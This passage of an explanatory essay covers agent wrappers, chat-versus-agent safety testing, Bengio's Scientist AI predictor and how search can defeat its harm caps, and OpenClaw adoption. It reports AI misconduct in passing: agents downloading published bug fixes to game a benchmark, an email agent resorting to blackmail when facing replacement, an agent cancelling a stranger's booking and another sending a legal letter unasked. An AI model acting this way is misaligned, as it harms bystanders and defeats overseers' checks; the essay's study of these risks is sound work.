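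Auto-GPT's script wrapped a model that OpenAI had trained mainly to continue text and answer people. Wrappers now often start with a model that has already been trained to act in a loop, with rewards for the outcome. Deploying such a model in a plain chat window doesn't undo that training.

### How much the wrapper adds

To measure the wrapper's contribution, researchers keep the model fixed and change the software around it. Some of the differences are large. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised wrapper and 55.4% with Claude Code. The survey reports a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, an older model. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was narrower, at 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it covers two models.

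Chance can produce differences of this size when a test is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four wrappers each on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Switching wrappers changed one model's score by 0.267, or four tasks. But repeating one model's run unchanged raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867, or by two tasks. All three models scored lowest with the ReAct-style wrapper, perhaps because developers now train models on structured tool calls and no longer rely on commands written in ordinary text.

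Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of switching wrappers with the effect of repeating the same run. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on real software bugs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching wrappers changed the outcome of a median 13%, the same as repeating the run, while switching models changed 26%. No wrapper was consistently best.

Some combinations of model and wrapper were exceptions. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other wrappers on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The choice of wrapper affected cost more noticeably. For one model, the most expensive wrapper cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

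Elaborate instructions can also add little. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on bank customer-service tasks. Some agents received written guides to the procedures, while others ran under a program that fixed the order of the stages. Neither method raised success on average, and the fixed order lowered it for four of the five models. The guides tended to help when the agent's search of the bank's documents returned incomplete results, but they tended to make no difference or do harm when the agent already had the right documents.

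Yet changing a single instruction can affect how well an agent performs. Rodionov changed one so that the agent would stop and report when it met difficulty. A script then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal, without any human advice. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, but made little difference on command-line tasks. It also used more tokens, so the gains may partly reflect extra computation.

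Rankings of models can also depend on the wrapper. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across wrappers, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the estimates are imprecise. A finding that the wrapper has little effect on one kind of task may therefore not hold for others.

All of these studies compare one working loop with another, since a model without any loop can't attempt the tasks. The most useful result for someone who wants to turn a chat model into an agent comes from mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool (a command line) and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, it solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks, while Claude Code solved 36 or 37 and OpenCode 38. With a model trained for such work, a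 user needs very little software to get most of the ability of a commercial agent, at least in programming.

Even a programmer who can add little to a model's ability can use the wrapper to limit what the model can reach. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published solution to the bug they were supposed to fix. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Lim and colleagues found that checking the customer's identity inside the tools that change bank accounts eliminated unauthorised changes (none in 467 attempts) without reducing success.

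### Whether behaviour in chat carries over

Developers often test a model's safety by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do or which action is right. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue, for four reasons, that the answers are poor evidence about the safety of agents built on the same model.

A model receives different inputs as an agent than it does in a questionnaire, which states the important facts in a few sentences. In one questionnaire example, a model is told that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would find a cheerful email about the update among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with nothing to mark it as a test of ethics. Research on wording has found that even trivial changes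 to a prompt can change a model's response, which is a reason to doubt that its answer to the questionnaire would predict what it does as an agent.

The outputs also differ, because a questionnaire usually offers a few prepared options, while an agent builds its own actions out of small steps that may each look harmless. An agent also interacts with its surroundings for a long time, whereas most questionnaires record a single response. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that a model makes more mistakes once its history contains earlier ones, an effect that a single response can't show.

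The fourth difference is internal processing. Wrappers prompt models to plan, reason and consult stored notes, which can change the result considerably. In one cited experiment, a simple wrapper raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%.

However, the puzzle result concerns ability, and a model could become more capable without behaving less safely. Two other findings that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite are more relevant. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when they run as agents. And when researchers applied standard training from human ratings to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

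A more direct test compares a model's answer about a situation with what it does in that situation. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) did this for ten models, using 48 short scenarios such as an instruction to clean up a downloads folder. In the first condition, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to proceed, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In the second, it received the task and a set of simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Every model consulted the user less often when it had to act, with the largest drop from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%.

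The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two conditions differed in several ways. For example, the acting models saw no proposed action, and their instructions never mentioned permission. Each model was still more likely to take an action in the scenarios where it had approved it more often, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The models' answers were a much worse guide to how often they would ask. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, the models followed the rules almost perfectly.

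Asking models to describe their own habits works worse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including tests of flattery and of policy violations by agents. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the measured behaviour. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect a rough picture of how AI systems behave and no special information about the model itself. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

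Other studies also found gaps between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers everyday agent tasks, all 14 models most often described themselves as openly admitting mistakes, but only one of them showed this behaviour more often than any other. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for some traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

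Other evidence suggests that behaviour does carry over. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports substantially predicted behaviour when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. That makes sense, because the model's earlier answers are then in its history and can influence what it writes next. The finding is less useful to a developer, because the safety test and the customers' agents run in separate conversations.

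Gringras's results are more encouraging. He tested six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals, first directly and then inside wrappers. A ReAct wrapper and one with several cooperating agents each changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The effects on individual models were sometimes much larger. With a wrapper that split questions into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on flattery and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The benchmarks still asked for answers rather than actions, so they show that a loop need not change what a model writes about these topics, but not what the model would do with a delete command.

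Training in chat can improve how agents act. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on written dilemmas that each called for a single response, then tested it as an agent. In scenarios where an email agent faced replacement and could resort to blackmail or other unethical acts, its rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a separate test of harmful requests to agents, its average harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. But in a variant that rewarded only agreement with a general statement of principles, the harm score rose to 26.7.

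This is good evidence that chat training can change how a model behaves as an agent, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider unlikely for current methods. But it doesn't show that the questionnaires are enough, since Zhang and colleagues measured the training's effect by running the model as an agent. Gringras likewise concludes that each combination of model and wrapper needs its own test. A developer can test its own products this way but not every script its customers write, and a working script may be ten lines long.

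## Choosing actions by asking a predictor about each one

A chat model learns from human writing and then from people's ratings of its answers, and either stage could give it unintended goals. Anyone who runs such a model in a loop may be starting with something already close to an agent. It should be harder to make an agent out of a system that has no goals and returns only probabilities. A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI designed to be safe, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI.

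### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer, given a question and its context. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same probability.

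According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, a way to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to report a probability, and its training should leave it without preferences. Small choices in training can create preferences. By the proposal's account, a classifier trained only to match its data has no preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class has one.

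Human writing is full of claims, requests and attempts to persuade, and a model that learns to continue it may also learn to imitate the aims behind it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore refines the design by proposing to label every item of training data as either a fact or a claim. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements. Nearly everything else would be recorded only as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards.

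The predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true as a separate question. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. One explanation is that the product is safe, and another might be that the company wants to sell it. Training has to include the first explanation explicitly, so that a user can later ask whether the product is safe and get more than a prediction of what people would say. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

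The other main requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to "care" about the effects of its outputs. The Scientist AI predictor would instead learn to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by starting with a broad range of theories and updating them on a fixed set of data. Events after deployment must not influence the updates or which trained version is kept. This rules out the bank's method of deploying several models and keeping the one with the smallest error a year later. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not reward it for causing them.

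Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, where a forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. Left and right are otherwise equivalent. If a predictor treats them symmetrically, any pull it exerts towards position +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, so it can't steer the marker to +5 from wherever it is. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

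Even an honest forecaster sometimes has to choose between outcomes. Suppose a bank's customers will leave their money in if they read that the bank has a 5% chance of collapse, and the chance will then be 5%. If they read 90%, they will withdraw their money, and the chance will be 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. In the 2026 design, software outside the predictor chooses between them by a written rule, such as publishing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. This rule is sensible, but in applying it the software also chooses what will happen to the bank.

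### What the safety bound covers

Training never produces a predictor that matches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce one whose errors are dangerous. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail then withholds any answer whose release would raise the risk of H too much, according to the predictor's own estimates. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the overall risk of H by more than a limit the designers set.

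The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped into bands with similar training loss. Before training, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C limits how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

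The proof is short because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because some harms require many errors that fit together. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 risky replies to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense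 of scale. They argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

They also have to assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. This assumption could be false even if every answer passed its check, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest and uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The bound limits the danger from goals that arise in the predictor during training, but a user can still supply goals.

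### Getting a policy out of probabilities

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. To get one from a predictor, a user needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a short program:

```
for each action on the list:
    benefit = probability that the goal is met if we take the action
    harm = probability that the harm occurs if we take the action
remove every action with harm above 0.05
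carry out the remaining action with the highest benefit
```

In symbols, the program chooses the action a with the highest Q(G | do(a)) among those with Q(H | do(a)) ≤ 0.05, where Q is the predictor's probability estimate, G is the goal and H is the harm. Here do(a) means that someone takes action a, which differs from learning that people have taken it. For example, people who delete old mail in bulk may rarely lose anything important, but perhaps only because most of them keep backups. Someone without a backup needs to know what would happen if she deleted her old mail in bulk.

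Suppose the owner of the full mailbox wants it to be less than half full by tonight, and counts losing a message she needs as the harm. The predictor gives these estimates:

| Action | Probability that the goal is met | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete advertisements more than a year old | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Delete everything that looks like an advertisement | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Let an agent delete mail until the mailbox is less than half full | 0.95 | 0.30 |

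Without the cap on harm, the program gives the mailbox to the agent. With a cap of 0.05, it deletes everything that looks like an advertisement, which could include email 57 and its warranty. With a cap of 0.02, it deletes only the old advertisements. With a cap of 0.005, no action qualifies, so the programmer also has to decide what the program does in that case.

The predictor gives the same six numbers in every case. The user supplies the goal and the cap, as with the shop's cut-off for fraud. If her program runs every hour with an updated description of the mailbox, the whole system is an agent.

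In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn a predictor into an agent in a similar way, on purpose or by accident. In their version, a program repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and adds the new observations to the next question, so the user doesn't have to list possible actions. With this method, the answers also depend on which kind of agent the predictor models, since a careful secretary and an impatient one would clear a mailbox differently.

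By April 2026, Bengio was presenting this way of turning a predictor into an agent as part of his plan. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could ask an honest predictor "agentic questions", such as how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He said that such questions were enough to produce a policy. He also said he was working on an agent with the same kind of guarantees as the predictor, which he expected to build using "the same kind of math". The paper on the predictor, published that summer, leaves the design of such an agent to later work.

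Bengio's question combines goal and safety in a single number, which makes a cap less necessary. For the agent in the mailbox example, the probability of meeting the goal without harm is between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on how often success and harm occur together. For deleting everything that looks like an advertisement, it is between 0.81 and 0.85, so that action ranks first even without a cap. But under this question, a lost message counts as no worse than a mailbox that is still too full. An action certain to meet the goal but with a 10% chance of harm would score 0.90, higher than all three, although a cap of 0.05 would reject it.

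The guardrail in the 2026 paper instead compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system does nothing. Suppose the owner has a 0.5% chance of losing an important message if she leaves the mailbox alone. Letting the agent act freely would multiply the odds of harm by about 85, and deleting everything that looks like an advertisement would multiply them by about 8. A limit of ten would block only the agent. But if a full mailbox rejects new mail, doing nothing might carry a 20% risk. The agent would then multiply the odds by only 1.7 and pass the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the safe option.

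All these rules also depend on what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the front of the list. It couldn't undo the cancellation when the user asked. A cap on harm to the user would have allowed the removal, because it harmed a stranger.

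### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the action with the best estimate tends to favour actions that the predictor has overrated, even if its estimates are unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose a program generates lists of emails to delete, asks a predictor how likely each list is to meet the owner's goal, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each list actually has a 70% chance. The predictor's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be 70% if the program asks about one list, about 78% if it asks about 10, about 83% for 100, and about 86% for 1,000. The chosen list still has a 70% chance of meeting the goal, however many lists the program compares.

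This example leads only to disappointment, but the same effect can defeat a cap on harm. Suppose 1,000 of the lists each have a true 10% chance of losing an important message, and the errors in the harm estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points. A list gets under the 5% cap only if its estimate is at least 5 points too low. Each list has just a 0.6% chance of this, but about six of the 1,000 will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. If these lists also delete the most mail, the program will almost certainly choose one whose risk was underestimated, even though the predictor's errors are random.

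In practice, a predictor's errors are rarely independent. If it misjudges similar lists in similar ways, 1,000 lists give it far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to make a large error. This weakens the effect, but searching more varied actions strengthens it again.

A perfect Bayesian predictor with correct starting assumptions wouldn't have this problem, because it already allows for how very high estimates tend to be too high. If the true chances of success vary between lists about as much as the errors do, the right correction is to move each estimate halfway to the average, so 80% becomes 75% when the average is 70%.

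A trained predictor only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, it may be overconfident on rare questions. They argue that such questions become a vanishing fraction of those that people ask. This is reassuring when someone asks one question and reads the answer, but much less so when a program asks thousands of questions and acts on the most extreme answer.

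The curse also undermines the reasoning behind the safety bound. In the chatbot example, the harm was nearly impossible because the guardrail had to make 10,000 particular errors. But if the chatbot's software can reword and resubmit rejected replies, and each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, it needs about 100 attempts per reply, or a million in total, which a computer can manage. The inequality would still hold, but R would no longer be small, because even predictors with ordinary, scattered errors would then count as dangerous.

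This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bengio and colleagues exclude both uncoordinated mistakes and agents built around the predictor. But the two exclusions interact, because a search for the best action can turn uncoordinated mistakes into a consistent bias towards risk, even if those mistakes are fairly harmless when people ask occasional questions. The 2025 paper gave a related warning that choosing plans with a high probability of success might mimic reward maximisation and have similar weaknesses.

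One remedy is to leave a margin for error. Bengio and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds when estimates are uncertain, but the margin also has to grow with the number of actions considered. To keep the chance that any of the 1,000 risky lists passes to about 1%, the owner would have to lower the cap from 5% to about 1.5%. The lower cap would also rule out deleting everything that looks like an advertisement, which has a harm estimate of 4%. She could instead consider fewer actions, but she might miss a good one.

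### When the best plan is to build an agent

Even a predictor that has no goals and makes no errors can give answers that favour handing control to an agent. For example, someone who asks for the plan most likely to cure a disease may get one that begins with building an AI agent to run the research.

Stuart Armstrong, who helped define oracles in *Thinking inside the box*, made a general argument of this kind in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal, using only resources that the person controls. The best plan makes the most effective use of those resources, including the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, then for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan. It might be a side effect, or the plan might lead people to consult the tool often and always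 follow its advice.

The main argument doesn't require the tool to want anything or to hide this part of its plan, although the title suggests the first and Armstrong adds that a tool with certain preferences might do the second. If putting an agent in charge makes success more likely, an accurate predictor will give that option a high probability. In the mailbox example, the agent had the best chance of meeting the goal, so the program without a cap chose it. Making the predictor more honest wouldn't change that choice.

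One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong's defenders can answer that the tool may stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan may require its user to build an agent. The same commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give people directions to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps searches only through routes, so it can't suggest building an agent, while Armstrong's argument applies to tools that search through plans of any kind.

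Scientist AI's predictor doesn't search for plans when it scores a list of actions written by a person. Building an agent can get the top score only if someone puts it on the list. This protection disappears if another program writes the list, and a user who wants good results from a capable predictor has a reason to use such a program.

A cap on harm can exclude the agent, as it did in the mailbox example, but only if H covers what the agent might do. The owner asked about losing a message, so the estimate would not count the harm from an agent that deleted nothing important but sent embarrassing replies to her colleagues. It would also leave out later losses if the question covered only tonight. The harms of creating an agent can be varied and slow to appear, so they are easy to omit from H.

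### Goals that people can read

Bengio and colleagues argue that any goals should be in ordinary software outside their predictor, where people can inspect them, and not in the numbers that training adjusts. The title of LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), reflects this aim. They don't claim that a system containing the predictor must be free of agency.

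Lu and Bengio describe how this would work for a software patch. A program outside the predictor receives the goal and proposes installing the patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. Other software compares these estimates with limits that people have set, then allows the installation, asks for approval or blocks it.

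This is an advantage over an agent whose goals come from training. Anyone who reads the mailbox program can see that its goal is to make space by tonight, notice that it doesn't mention warranties, and add them to the definition of harm. Changing the cap from 0.05 to 0.02 takes a few seconds, and the effect on the choice is easy to check. The owner of a trained agent would have to infer its goals from its behaviour, which may be different during a test.

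A goal that is easy to read can still be badly chosen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. They say they don't need one because, in their analysis, the definition affects only the guardrail. But a program that looks for the most effective action under a cap on harm does need one, because if the definition omits some kind of harm, and harmful shortcuts of that kind work well, the program will tend to find them.

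The system may also contain goals that are not in the code. Bengio and colleagues allow the outside software to get its proposals from an untrusted agent, with the predictor checking them. The agent's goals would still be hidden and could influence which actions reach the list. The check would catch a proposal that the predictor identifies as harmful, but not one that merely served the agent's purposes better than the user's.

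Finally, the 2026 design requires people to inspect these rules, but a user who writes her own ten-line program can leave out both the inspection and the cap. Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee didn't extend to "bad people" using the AI for something bad, and that someone could simply remove the guardrail. The mailbox owner has no bad intentions, but she might also remove the cap if it kept blocking the action that would clear her mailbox.

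## Why users adopt agent software, and what providers can prevent

The mailbox owner might remove her cap on harm because it kept her from clearing her mailbox. Checking answers by hand also gets in the way, because it delays the result. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that such delays will lead users to replace tools with agents, and that agents will be more intelligent than tools. If he is right, a company that offers a model only for answering questions can expect its customers to look for ways around the limit.

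### The human step as a bottleneck

Suppose a model takes 2 minutes to draft a reply to a customer, and an employee takes 8 minutes to check it. The company could buy a faster model, stop checking replies, or do both.

| Arrangement | Drafting (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, with check | 2 | 8 | 10 | – |
| Model ten times as fast, with check | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 18% |
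| Current model, no check | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Model ten times as fast, no check | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 98% |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Here f is 0.2 for the drafting step, so a model ten times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.22. Even an instant model would manage only 1.25. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, where programs compete to place orders first. If human oversight accounts for half the delay, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

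The speedup from dropping the check also grows as the model gets faster. Dropping it makes the process 5 times as fast with the current model and 41 times as fast with the faster one. A company that kept the check with its first model therefore has a stronger reason to drop it after each upgrade.

These figures leave out the mistakes that a check catches. Let q be the chance that checking a reply catches a mistake, and L the number of minutes the mistake would have wasted. Spending the 8 minutes saves time overall if q × L is more than 8. If a mistake takes four hours to fix, checking saves time if it catches a mistake in more than 1 in 30 replies. Some mistakes are far more expensive. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. He doesn't find the loss surprising, because a firm with enough people in the process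 to prevent it would have been too slow to make a profit.

Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers q, and people can introduce their own mistakes. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

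Unlike chess, which has exact rules and a clear winner, an office task often depends on what somebody meant by a short request. In November 2026, the foundation that runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, published a test of 13 models on 100 everyday tasks involving emails, receipts, spreadsheets and similar files. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the best models completed only about six tasks in ten. With about four in ten tasks failing, if a check caught every failure, spending 8 minutes checking each task would save time on average whenever a missed failure wasted more than 8/0.4 = 20 minutes.

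But a quick check would probably miss many of these failures. About half of them were omissions, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the information it left out. Someone who reads only the finished summary can't see what is missing. The time pressure that Gwern describes is real, but whether it justifies skipping the check on tasks like these depends on how much harm the mistakes would do.

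### Whether acting makes a system more capable

The bottleneck argument would apply even if tools and agents were equally intelligent. Gwern also argues that a system learns more and answers better when it can choose actions.

A system can need far less data if it chooses which data to collect. Suppose it has to learn the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With randomly chosen test temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 results. If it chooses them itself, it can test the midpoint, rule out half the range and repeat, which takes about 10 tests. Few real problems are this simple, but the same idea lets a system request the examples it would learn most from.

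AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. At that stage it was a tool in Gwern's sense. It became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it reach positions that were not in the records.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose only to answer questions, so it can always match a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof compares only performance, so a tool could still be safer or easier to check.

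Many of Gwern's examples are actions inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an input to focus on or how long to keep calculating. Others happen only during training. A developer can use all of these and then release a system that only answers, just as AlphaGo could display its preferred move for a person to play. This argument applies more to how developers will train models than to what users will do with them. It is a bigger problem for the Scientist AI proposal, which forbids training that rewards predictions for their consequences, than for a company that only withholds tools.

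Letting a model act helps users when a good answer depends on information missing from the question. In the mailbox example, the warranty in email 57 survived because the model could open the email. But a program that could open messages but not delete them would also have found the warranty. In such cases, a user can get the better answer without giving the model the risky part of the task.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents will specialise more than they compete. He argues that training a model to predict fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and he calls the result an "intelligence forklift". He estimates that this training used 99.9% of the computing power for GPT-3.5, and a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot. On this view, most of the intelligence in future systems would come from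 large predictors with no agency, and agents would be one specialised use of them. Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't argue that a human must approve every step.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have since trained models heavily on multi-step tasks with rewards for success, so the adapter has probably become less light. But even if Barak is right that nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from prediction, that is a problem for anyone who wants predictors to remain predictors, because someone with a good predictor would need to add very little to make an agent.

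### OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows what users did when a wrapper became free and easy to install. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. As Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains, it has no AI model of its own, so the user picks an existing one, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and OpenClaw lets that model run commands and change files on the user's computer. The user sends instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

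UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes agent software in which a program called the Gateway runs continuously and passes text between the messaging apps, the user's tools and the model. Every 30 minutes by default, the Gateway starts the action loop with a checklist from a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The model then either acts on an item or reports that nothing needs doing. Incoming messages and other timers can also start the loop. A user who adds "look for bills that are due this week" to the file doesn't have to ask again.

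The model still receives text and returns text. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on Mac computers, captured the instructions that OpenClaw sends to a model. They are more than 33,000 characters long, list 53 "skills" (written guides to particular tasks) and end with seven of the user's own files, including the checklist.

People have used OpenClaw to send email, manage calendars and check in for flights. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds smart-home devices and stock trades to these uses. A Scientific American reporter forwarded voice memos to his OpenClaw agent, which found and installed transcription software and saved the transcripts to his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to phone him, and it called while he was finishing the article. His friend planned to give another agent a payment card with a $100 limit.

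The most widely shared stories were more dramatic. UN University Campus Computing Centre repeats one about an agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and another about an agent that sent a legal rebuttal to an insurer without being asked. A chat model without a wrapper could have drafted these messages but not sent them, though such anecdotes don't show what is typical.

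### How many people used it, and how

Accounts of OpenClaw's growth most often cite its number of stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is a public bookmark that takes one click to add. OpenClaw had about 116,000 stars when Scientific American's article appeared around the end of January 2026, and 196,000 by 15 February, according to Willison (2026). It passed 360,000 by May but had only a little over 370,000 in August. The stars show a burst of interest in the spring that had mostly passed by the summer.

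*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, reports second-hand figures that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April 2026. These imply about six users per copy, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that people generally install the program for themselves. *ASTELD* also reports that OpenClaw had no customers among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 180 startups had built businesses around it, but together they earned about $320,000 a month, or less than $2,000 each on average.

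Activity around the program also fell after the spring. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the public registry where users share skills. Listings nearly doubled from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, but users had created most of them in March and April. Changes to OpenClaw's own code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June.

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. Automatic screening classed about 187,000 of them, roughly one in six, as first-hand accounts of using OpenClaw or trying to. The rest were second-hand or gave too little detail to judge.

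Ma and colleagues then had a language model classify 73,093 of the first-hand posts by what mattered to the writer and whether the writer got it. Overall, 55% did. The rate was 77% in posts mainly about autonomy, where the writer wanted to pursue their own goals while the agent acted for them, but 35% in posts about a run's resource use and cost. In a sample of the autonomy posts, the researchers found users giving the agent more access and rarely taking any back. One user was arranging a telephone number and a debit card for the agent. Other users kept the agent after repeated failures but gave it less ambitious work.

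This supports Gwern's claim that people want agents, at least for people who discuss OpenClaw on Reddit. Enthusiasts probably write more than people who try a program once and delete it, and one person may have written many of the posts. The posts are also users' own accounts, with no independent check on what the agents did.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that live OpenClaw agents rarely used their access and timers to act on their own, which surprised the researchers. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Part of the reason was that software faults often kept scheduled tasks from starting. But even after an upgrade in February 2026, the agents acted on their own only when explicitly told to. Newer models may behave differently.

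### What went wrong

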